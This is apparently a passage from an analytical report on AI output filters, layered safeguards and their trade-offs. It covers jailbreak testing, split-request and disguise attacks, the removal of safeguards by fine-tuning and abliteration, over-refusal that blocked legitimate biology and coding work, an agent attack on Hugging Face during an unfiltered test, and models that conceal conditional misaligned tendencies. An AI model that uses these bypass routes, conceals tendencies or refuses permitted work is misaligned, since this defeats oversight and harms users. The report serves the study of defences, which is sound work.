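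From this data the researchers trained two classifiers, both of them fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the whole request before the model answers. The output classifier has a harder job, because chat users see an answer while the model is still writing it. After each token it computes a score $z_t$ for how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The filter tracks the highest probability so far,

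$$s_t = \max_{\tau \le t}\, \sigma(z_\tau),$$

and stops the answer when $s_t$ passes a threshold. The maximum reflects the fact that a stop is final. Training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, since only the highest-scoring token then provides a learning signal, so the researchers began with the separate scores and moved gradually to the maximum.

Some text reaches the user before the filter stops an answer. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the filter blocked 96.7% of the attempts, but in 1.17% of them the part already on screen was harmful. The leak rate could therefore be as high as 4.5%, rather than the 3.3% that a test on finished answers would give.

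### Two systems in one paper

The best-known results from January 2025 come from two different systems. One was a prototype that Anthropic invited people to attack, offering up to \$15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its test questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it in total. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half as much detail as an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

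The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed topics and new thresholds. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% in automated tests, but the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype.

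### A cheaper successor

An answer can look harmless alone but be harmful when read with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with the request. This used 50% more compute than the older design.

To lower the cost, they put a much cheaper check in front. If the first check costs $c_1$ per exchange, the full classifier costs $c_2$, and the first check passes on a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost is

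$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

The first check can flag many harmless exchanges, because a flag only sends the exchange to a second classifier. But it must miss very few harmful ones, because the second classifier only examines exchanges that the first check flags.

In the final system, the first check is a linear probe on the model's own activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to a language-model filter, and the system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. This combination works better than two language models together, apparently because the probe and the language model make different mistakes.

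Training the probe raised a problem with labels. The training data marks a whole exchange as harmful, but a harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentences. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 50% prediction on that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens, to smooth out isolated spikes, and gave position $t$ the weight

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

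where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ is now a constant that controls how sharply the weights differ. Positions where the probe finds nothing harmful get almost no weight, so it can call the opening harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight.

Paid testers attacked four systems. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's.

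| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the last row rests on one vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. If that system were as weak as the oldest one, testers would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. This is somewhat better evidence that judging the request and answer together helps,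 though the test questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks (ones that work across most questions in a subject) for the system in the third row, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic measured the 0.38 and 0.05 figures differently, so the change between them cannot be read as a nearly eightfold drop in refusals. The earlier figure is the increase in refusals on a sample of conversations. The later one is the share of all queries that the filter flagged during a month of live traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, when it ran in the background without enforcing its decisions. The table gives a fairer comparison, in which refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, although those two rates come from different models and different weeks of traffic.

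### Why most flagged requests are harmless

When restricted requests are rare, most of the requests a filter flags can be harmless, even if it flags a very small share of harmless requests. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 belongs to the restricted category, and that a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. Out of a million requests, 100 are in the category, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags about 500 harmless ones, so about 16% of the 595 flagged requests belong to the category.

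In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is in the category, the filter has recall $r$, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless requests, then the precision is

$$q = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With $f = 0.38\%$ the filter flags 3,800 harmless requests in the same million, and the precision falls to about 2%. Better recall hardly helps. Catching 99% instead of 95% raises the precision at $f = 0.05\%$ from 16.0% to 16.5%. (The example borrows the two published rates as if every refusal were a mistake, although some were presumably correct.)

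A developer who suspended every flagged account would therefore punish mostly innocent people. If false blocks are independent, a heavy user who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one at a false-block rate of 0.05%, and a 98% chance at 0.38%.

False blocks are not independent in practice, because they concentrate on people whose work resembles the restricted category. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in refusals on harmless chemistry questions than on general traffic. The average false-block rate across all users can therefore be very low even when a chemist finds the product almost unusable.

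### Choosing the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the developer decides how high it must be before the filter blocks. Suppose that the score is an accurate probability $p$ that the text is in the category. Let $L$ be the cost of delivering a restricted output and $K$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when $pL > (1-p)K$, which means

$$p > \frac{K}{K+L}.$$

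If a leak is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the threshold for blocking is about a 0.1% probability of harm, so the filter should block a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. For a verbal tic, a false block is probably worse than a leak, so the threshold should be above 50%.

In practice, the scores are not accurate probabilities and nobody knows $L$, so developers adjust thresholds on test data. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their two classifiers. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while raising the false-alarm rate on ordinary multi-turn chats by no more than 0.5 percentage points. They set looser limits for single questions and for harmless requests that look suspicious.

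Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same trade-off as a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks anyway. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. With a wide margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter tends to unlock only these probably harmless requests.

Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls, which led Anthropic to withdraw the model for over two weeks. Anthropic said several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that this classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

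A developer can justify a lower threshold by reducing $K$, so that each false block does less harm. For example, when Fable 5's filter blocks a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers it instead, so the user still gets a reply, though of somewhat lower quality.

### False blocks in use

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in August. Changing the classifier's threshold can produce such a drop on its own, but the classifier then misses more harmful requests, which a better classifier can avoid. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate, so outsiders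 cannot tell how much of the 85% came from better accuracy.

Complaints continued into the autumn. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, as saying in September that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. This is one founder's account of his customers, not a measurement. Anthropic told users of its new model, Fable 5.1, to expect 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and said some would get roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity.

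The filter had caused problems for researchers earlier. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. When only some prompts are passed on, the score combines the results of both models. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

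A filter is worse when users can't see it, because a blocked response then looks like a bad answer and they don't know to complain or go elsewhere. Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard against some uses in developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had apologised and made the safeguard visible, and had warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

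### Dual use and hidden intent

More training data can fix a classifier that confuses cooking with chemical weapons, but it helps less when the same text has both good and bad uses. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Similarly, researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

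IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign groups, and handles each differently. Since the filter cannot observe intent, the rules rely on features of the task that tend to correlate with intent. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model may look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of what they protect, and attackers often do not. The rule errs when it blocks a defender who has only the compiled program or allows an attacker who targets open-source software.

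Filters have even more trouble with knowledge that is split over several harmless-looking requests. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers divided a task into requests that Anthropic's policy permits. Four of these sessions produced an exploit with the help of a second, weaker model, and the other six produced nothing that worked. Two other testing companies had less success. 10a Labs got nothing that an attacker could use from over 6,700 prompts, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan obtained useful information for 2 of 200 queries.

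Lowering the threshold would not solve split requests, since each part is acceptable by itself. The developer has to look for patterns across conversations, and both Anthropic and OpenAI analyse usage afterwards for signs of misuse. They can then close the account, but the user has already read the earlier outputs.

An imperfect filter can still be valuable against long procedures. Sharma and colleagues imagine a process of 50 steps that must all succeed. Someone with an unrestricted model has a 95% chance of success at each step. Based on their most successful tester's results, they assume that an attacker using the filtered model gets full detail for 60% of the steps and only partial detail for the rest, which lowers the chance of success at those steps to 50%. The average chance per step is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$, so the chance of finishing falls from $0.95^{50} \approx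 7.7\%$ to $0.77^{50} \approx 0.0002\%$. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that failed steps can't be retried. Someone who notices a failure can ask again, so the real benefit is probably much smaller.

### What no filter can recognise

Part of the difficulty is mathematical and would remain with a perfect classifier. Let $P_h$ be the distribution of texts from people with a harmful purpose and $P_b$ the distribution from people with a legitimate one. For any filter that judges only the text,

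$$r - f \;\le\; \max_A \bigl|P_h(A) - P_b(A)\bigr|,$$

where $A$ ranges over all sets of texts. The right-hand side, called the total variation distance, is 1 if the two groups never send the same text and 0 if their texts are statistically identical. The bound holds because the texts that a filter blocks are themselves one such set $A$.

If attackers imitate researchers well enough to bring the distance down to 0.2, a filter that catches 95% of the attackers must block at least 75% of the researchers. More training can't lower that minimum, so the developer must either accept blocking many researchers, as Anthropic did when it blocked almost all biology, or use information from outside the text, such as who the user is.

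Filters also face a computational limit, because a well-encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key. A filter could not tell a harmless encrypted answer from a harmful one, so its only safe option would be to block everything it cannot read. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication for a similar reason. Real disguises are far weaker than encryption, and they make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on difficult science questions with Claude Opus 4. One cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and the other cut it to 32.3%. Because the two results differ so much, the researchers worry that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

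A probe on the activations may help here, since the model has to process the content in some form to write about it. This isn't guaranteed to work, and Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

### One model at several levels of access

A filter is separate from a model's weights, so a developer can run one model with different filters for different users. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for everyone and has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards. Only vetted people and organisations can use it directly, and vetting provides information about them that a filter cannot get from the text.

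Fable 5.1's cyber filter follows the design of the 2026 classifiers. A probe checks all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, and the filter uses both their scores to determine whether to block the request. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8 then answers the blocked request.

The filter makes a large difference. In one test with safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for known flaws in a version of Firefox in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic reports no such scores for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's classifiers triggered consistently on all the cyber evaluations, so Anthropic concludes that it performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them. This evidence is convincing for tasks that are plainly about hacking but weaker for disguised tasks, where attacks by outside testers are a better guide.

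OpenAI also gives some users more access than others to GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability under its own framework. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the general release helps with defensive work such as secure code review but blocks exploit creation. According to Fortune (2026), the US government and companies in a trusted access programme can use more of the model's cyber capabilities, and OpenAI plans to admit others once it is confident that the model helps defenders without enabling too much misuse.

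Filters are only part of Astra's restrictions. OpenAI combines refusals learned in training, classifiers around the model and later detection of misuse. It has used classifiers on activations since GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. Fable and Mythos have the same weights and differ only in the safeguards around them, but the published descriptions of Astra do not establish whether the same is true of its tiers.

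### Where the filter is not running

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that the production safeguards were turned off for the test, and that OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that they would have prevented the attack. Developers have good reasons to test a model without its filters, but the filters can't prevent harm during those tests.

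Anyone who downloads published weights can also permanently run the model without the developer's filter. Without the filter, $b(x,y)$ is zero and the visible rate $V(C \mid x)$ equals the model's own rate $P_\theta(C \mid x)$. A thief who copies private weights can do the same. The weights that serve Fable 5.1's users also contain Mythos 5.1's exploit-writing ability, so the restriction on Fable 5.1 lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps those weights secure.

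## What stacking several restrictions gains and costs

No single method covers everything, so developers combine them, as OpenAI did with the goblins. Whether another layer is worth adding depends on what it covers that the others miss. In the table below, M marks a cell based on measurement (often in small models), I marks an inference from how the method works, and U marks an unknown.

| | Data curation | Example answers and preferences | Reward penalty | System prompt | Filter |
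|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on | Weights, through the text the model learns from (I) | Weights, through model answers (I) | Weights, through the score (I) | The text the model reads before answering (I) | Delivery of the answer (I) |
| Unusual prompts | Holds for missing facts, unless the prompt supplies them (M) | 3% to 48% of adversarial prompts got through (M) | Unknown against deliberate attacks (U) | 85% compliance when users object, on average (M) | One serious break in about 198,000 attack queries, for the best system (M) |
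| Changed weights | Best of the five, though long retraining works (M) | Poor: six steps undid one model's refusals (M) | Mixed, on planted faults (M) | Probably poor, since models learn obedience in training (I) | No protection once someone else runs the weights (I) |
| False refusals | Depends on how the model then learns to refuse (M) | 1% to 62% of harmless but alarming questions (M) | Unknown (U) | 21% of near-miss requests, in one model (M) | 0.05% of ordinary traffic, more in related fields (M) |
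| Harm to other abilities | Small outside the subject (M) | Some loss on exam questions (M) | None seen in coding tests (M) | Worse answers from small models (M) | None to the model itself (I) |
| Cost and time to change | Under 1% of training compute, but a change means new pretraining (M) | Another training run (I) | Another training run and a good detector (I) | Minutes, plus extra text in every request (I) | Minutes for a threshold, longer for a new classifier (I) |
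| Reversibility | Under $100 of computing, plus finding the text (M) | Easy, by more training (M) | Probably easy, by more training (I) | Delete the line (M) | Switch it off (M) |

For a developer who publishes a model's weights, the choice depends largely on the row on changed weights, because anyone who downloads the model can leave out the system prompt and the filter. That leaves the three training methods, of which only data curation has held up against long retraining on the forbidden subject. For a company that keeps its weights private, the row matters mainly if someone steals them or if customers can fine-tune the model.

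The false-refusal row seems to favour filters heavily, but its figures come from different kinds of prompt. The 0.05% is a share of ordinary traffic, while the 62% comes from XSTest, whose harmless questions are meant to look dangerous. Filters can do badly on XSTest too. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that putting a filter called Jev in front of a model raised refusals from 3 to 27 of the test's 250 harmless questions, and that most of the 27 came from the filter. (One of the original three was really an answer, about pineapples joining political parties, which a keyword search mistook for a refusal.)

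Data curation also has to start early, whereas a developer can edit a system prompt at any point. Rathi and Radford began masking medical tokens at different points in pretraining, in models of up to 521 million parameters, and found that the filter became far less effective the later it started. A developer who discovers an unwanted habit in a trained model has therefore missed most of the benefit of curation.

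### Matching the method to the category

For dangerous knowledge, data curation is the natural first layer, as long as the developer can identify the subject before pretraining and accept a model that knows less about it. An output filter is the natural second layer if the model stays on the developer's servers. A reward penalty is poorly suited to this category because the model would have to write weapon instructions during training before it could be penalized for them.

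Attitudes and verbal habits call for almost the opposite choice. They are expressed in ordinary words, so deleting training data does little, whereas adding good examples or training on preferences can change how the model uses those words. Penalties also work if the developer keeps updating the detector. A filter makes little sense against a verbal tic, since losing a whole answer is worse than reading one overused word, such as "goblin". A line in the system prompt is a reasonable stopgap until the next training run.

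When a restriction depends on who is asking, the model needs the knowledge, so the developer can't remove it and has to rely on training the model to give safe partial answers, on filters, and on vetting users. The training is still a compromise. Nguyen and colleagues looked for a post-training method that spread refusal beyond a few fragile components, preserved general ability, and let developers correct the behaviour with small edits. None of the three methods they tested did all of this.

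### Multiplying leaks and adding refusals

*Defence in depth* means putting several protections in the way of the same harm, so that one of them can fail without the harm occurring. The usual argument for it is arithmetic. If layer $i$ misses a share $m_i$ of restricted outputs and the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is

$$m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n.$$

Multiplying leak rates of 10%, 5% and 2% gives a combined rate of 0.01%, or one prompt in 10,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same calculation and objects that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much each one helps.

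Now suppose that 1% of prompts defeat every layer, perhaps because they use a disguise that none of the developers thought of. The leak rate is then at least 1%, a hundred times the first estimate. If $c$ is the share of prompts that defeat everything, and the layers fail independently on the rest, the total is

$$c + (1-c)\prod_i \frac{m_i - c}{1-c}.$$

With these numbers, the total leak rate is 1.004%. Halving the first layer's leak rate from 10% to 5% lowers the total only to 1.002%, so the improvement barely helps unless it also reduces $c$. An attacker who finds prompts in that 1% and reuses them will get a higher leak rate.

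For two layers, the effect of a partial overlap has a simple form. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with probability

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

Two layers with leak rates of 10% and 5% together let through 0.5% if their failures are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), but about 2.5% if $\rho = 0.3$. Adding the weaker layer to the stronger one therefore cuts the leak rate about in half when $\rho = 0.3$, compared with tenfold when $\rho = 0$.

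False refusals combine differently, because a single layer is enough to block a harmless request. If layer $i$ wrongly blocks a share $f_i$ of harmless requests, the stack blocks a share between the largest $f_i$ and the sum of all $f_i$. For example, layers with rates of 1%, 2% and 3% together block between 3% and 6% of harmless requests. These bounds assume that each layer blocks the same requests in the stack as it does alone, which is not a safe assumption.

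### Do layers fail independently?

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques for alignment in general on seven ways they could fail, to see how much their failures overlap. It points out that stacking the techniques would add no protection if they all failed under the same conditions. The comparison is conceptual, but more recent experiments have measured the overlap.

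In the most direct study, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is fairly easy to attack. The safeguards included a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, two probes on the model's internal states, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and an "aggregator" that answers several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. They then ran an automated search that adapted to each safeguard in turn, looking for prompts that would get harmful answers to 100 requests.

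The search succeeded on 74% of requests with no safeguard and on 3% with the guard model alone. The aggregator alone lowered the rate to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference. With all seven in place, the search succeeded on 2.3% of requests, so adding the other six to the guard model reduced the rate very little.

Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also tested the six safeguards together without the guard. Multiplying their separate leak rates would give about 14%, but the actual rate was 57%. Most of the difference arises because each separate test had the same model behind the safeguard, so multiplying the rates counts the model's own refusals six times. The best safeguard alone let through 65%, so adding the other five lowered the leak rate by only about seven percentage points.

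A better prediction counts only the requests on which each of the six safeguards had failed on its own, but at 47% it was still too low. The paper attributes the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the search may explain much of it. A request drops out of the count if the search happens to fail against just one of the six, which lowers the prediction. One pair showed a similar gap, with 72% measured and 65% predicted, although the two can't have interacted much, since they had blocked only 0 and 7 of 800 attack prompts in another test.

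The paper's analysis of correlations supports the same conclusion. Failures of the safeguards other than the guard had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, but these are weak evidence of shared blind spots, because two independent runs of the search against the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and this accounted for about 71% of the association between safeguards. Swapping one weak safeguard for another of a different design would not have helped much with the easier requests.

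The choice of attack mattered more than the number of layers. In a second attack, a language model rewrote each request after reading the target's replies. This attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first attack, while trying about a thirtieth as many prompts. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have greatly overestimated how well the guard worked.

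Stacking also led to more refusals of harmless prompts. Of 100 harmless prompts, the seven safeguards each refused between 8 and 39, and 60 were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard refused alone. The encouraging system prompt and the garbled copies both change what the model reads, and together they seem to have caused refusals that neither caused separately. On a second set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, the stack refused 398 of 400. The other model tested, Llama-2, refused every harmless prompt with all seven layers. Both models are small, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial products, but they show that a developer can't calculate a stack's false refusals from separate tests of each safeguard.

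### Choosing layers that differ

Layers based on different mechanisms share fewer misses, at least when nobody is attacking them. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a database. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions still missed 5.2% when combined, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone but 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the expected 1.4%.

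Yang also found that improving one layer does not necessarily improve the stack. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed. On unfamiliar material, the rules missed over half of the dangerous actions, and anyone who knows the rules can write an action that avoids them.

Claude's filters, which pair a probe with a language-model classifier, are an example of the same idea that is closer to restricting answers. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an outside classifier's scores than two outside classifiers' scores correlated with each other. They chose the weights for each combination using the same data they tested it on, so the measured gains from combining are probably a little too high.

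A flag from the probe only triggers the second classifier, so the two layers' false refusals do not simply add up. Their misses do, because the second classifier never receives a harmful exchange that the probe lets pass.

### Data filtering with circuit breaking

Layers can also be useful because they stop different attacks. O'Brien and colleagues combined their filtered training data with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. Let $h_0$ be the original model's internal state and $h_\theta$ the state of the model in training. In its usual form, the method minimises

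$$a\,\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x_{\text{harm}}),\, h_0(x_{\text{harm}}))\bigr) + b\,\bigl\|h_\theta(x_{\text{safe}}) - h_0(x_{\text{safe}})\bigr\|,$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes the state for harmful text until it is at right angles to the original one, so that the rest of the network can no longer use it. The second keeps the states for harmless text where they were. The researchers applied this at six depths in the network. In some models they added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the internal states during training to bring out the unwanted behaviour and then trains against it.

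The results for biothreat questions were as follows.

| Attack | Filtered data | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen example questions and answers in the prompt | Some resistance | More resistance | Resists |
| Disturbing the internal states | Depends on the question format | Depends on the question format | Better than either alone |
| Fine-tuning on biothreat text | Resists | Fails | Resists, perhaps slightly better |
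| Supplying a paper that contains the answer | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Fine-tuning, then supplying the paper | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The combination was clearly worth having, and it did about as well as the separate methods on the other tests. Its failure in the last row follows from the two rows above it. Filtering never stopped the model from using a paper in its prompt, so circuit breaking was the only protection against that attack. Once fine-tuning damages circuit breaking, the model can take the missing biology from the paper without having to relearn it.

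So the pair gives wide coverage but little redundancy, because an attacker who can both change the weights and supply documents never has to defeat both protections at once. The fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so the compute would not deter a determined attacker. Chains of filters have a similar weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie and colleagues in which attackers defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another.

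### Switching layers on and off

The most useful test of a layer is to remove it from the full stack and see what gets through. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text tries to override the developer's instructions. None of 5,000 attacks produced a leak with every defence on, but 23 did when the output filter was removed. The output filter alone also allowed no leaks, so the other layers added no measurable protection while it was working. They did limit the damage without it, since the worst of the 23 leaks scored only 0.1 for severity. Zero leaks in 5,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.06%, and an attacker who adapts to the filter could do better.

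Layers applied during training can also make each other redundant. Tice and colleagues found that removing discussion of AI gave a small benefit beyond that of adding good examples, but this extra benefit largely disappeared after post-training. They conclude that the filtering was not worth its complexity in their setting. Their result concerns an attitude rather than knowledge, so a developer should not expect post-training to make up for unfiltered weapons knowledge in the same way.

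In other cases, one training layer strengthens the next. For example, removing medical tokens helped a model learn to refuse health questions. Rathi and Radford found that this advantage persisted when they replaced written refusals with a single refusal symbol, and that masking tokens or filtering whole documents again gave no advantage. The benefit therefore depends on the filtering method, even when the subject and refusal training are the same.

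*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) tested whether combined training resists *abliteration*, which deletes from a model's internal states the direction that controls refusal. Abliteration easily undid training on refusals alone or on harmful text rewritten to be safer. It was less effective against a combination of filtered data, rewritten text, refusals and tags attached to the training text, probably because the combined training gave the model several internal signals of harm, so deleting one left others in place.

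### Layers in released models

When a developer reports several layers of safeguards, they may not all cover the same harms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists both filtered pretraining data and safety training. The data filter removed sexual content and personal information, and the report leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. For safety training, the developers trained a separate copy of the model on the principles it should follow, then trained the final model to learn from both that copy and a more capable one. Safety training may therefore be the only one of these layers that applies to a question about weapons, whereas both apply to a request for someone's home address.

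OpenAI's combination of trained refusals, classifiers and later detection is better matched to a single category, cyber abuse. OpenAI says it has strengthened these safeguards with each launch since February 2026. Later detection happens after the user has received the answer, so multiplying its miss rate by those of the other safeguards would give the wrong leak rate for a single request.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a change made six days after publication, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The warning concerns tests of the model's alignment, but it applies equally to a stack of filters. If a stack never fails in testing, its filters may share no weakness, or the testers may have missed one.

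Stacking may also lead each team to take less care, because it expects the other layers to catch its mistakes. A filter can encourage this, because when it blocks the outputs that refusals miss, the post-training team may not notice that refusals have become less reliable. If teams do take less care, adding a layer would raise the leak rates of the existing layers, and calculations based on the old rates would not show the increase.

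The objection is plausible, but direct evidence from AI developers is lacking. The closest case is Anthropic's repeated exposure of reasoning text to the reward, which Redwood Research tentatively attributed to divided responsibility. Divided responsibility can lead to mistakes, but the case does not suggest that extra safeguards made anyone careless. Astra is slight evidence against the objection, since OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably while also strengthening the filters. A developer could test the objection by measuring each layer at every release with the others switched off, and checking whether the older layers get worse after a new one is added.

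## Do restrictions make hidden tendencies harder to detect?

People kept seeing goblins in ChatGPT's answers, which led OpenAI to find the reward that encouraged them. If a filter had deleted every mention of a creature from those answers in November 2025, nobody would have complained, and the reward might have continued to shape new models. A restriction that works removes the outputs that testers rely on to detect a tendency, so a developer could improve the product's behavior while understanding the underlying model less well.

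A hidden tendency may be *rare*, so that a tester has to read thousands of answers to see it once. It may be *conditional*, common when the prompt contains a certain cue and absent otherwise. Or the model may *conceal* it by denying it or feigning ignorance when asked. Testers can find a rare tendency by collecting more samples, but they won't find a conditional one if no test prompt contains the cue. Concealment defeats only the tests that rely on the model's answers about itself.

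The argument that restrictions hide tendencies applies only if the model still has the tendency after being restricted. It has three premises: testers have less evidence when fewer cases are visible, training against a detector leaves in place whatever the detector misses, and upper layers such as filters hide the lower ones from anyone who can test only the finished product.

### Counting samples

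If a restricted output reaches the tester with probability $V$ on each independent try, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ tries reaches 95% at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-V)} \approx \frac{3}{V}.$$

The table applies this to an invented model that starts at 2%. Training lowers the rate to 0.1%, and a filter then catches 95% of what remains.

| What the tester samples | Rate | Samples to see one case | Samples to estimate the rate to within a fifth |
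|---|---|---|---|
| Model before restriction | 2% | 150 | 4,700 |
| Model after training | 0.1% | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| Trained model behind the filter | 0.005% | 60,000 | 1.9 million |

Each layer makes the output 20 times rarer, so with both in place a tester needs 400 times as many samples to find it. Someone also has to judge those samples, and a judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers would raise about 300 false alarms in 60,000 samples, alongside three real cases.

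Fewer cases therefore mean less evidence, but the number of conversations needed to find one rises only in proportion to their rarity. At 0.005%, a million conversations contain about 50 restricted outputs, compared with 20,000 before. That rate is hardly worth investigating for a verbal tic, but it may be far too high for weapon instructions. A product with ten million conversations a day would deliver 500 such outputs daily, even if a test of several thousand answers found none.

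Testers also don't have to sample at random. If they can find prompts that raise the rate to 5%, about 60 samples are enough.

A clean test may mean that the tendency is gone. Suppose a tester thinks training is equally likely to have removed the tendency or to have left it appearing in 0.1% of answers. After 3,000 clean answers, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of removal. But if the surviving tendency would appear only after a particular cue, and none of the 3,000 prompts contained that cue, the tester would expect clean answers either way and the odds stay even.

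### Behaviour that needs a cue

Dubiński and colleagues, in *Conditional misalignment*, found that common repairs can leave a model in that state. They tested three remedies for emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that narrow bad training can cause, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The remedies were mixing benign examples into the bad data, training on benign examples afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*. In inoculation prompting, developers add a prompt during training that describes the bad behaviour as allowed or wanted, then leave it out when the model is in use. They hope that, because the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour, training won't make the model bad in general.

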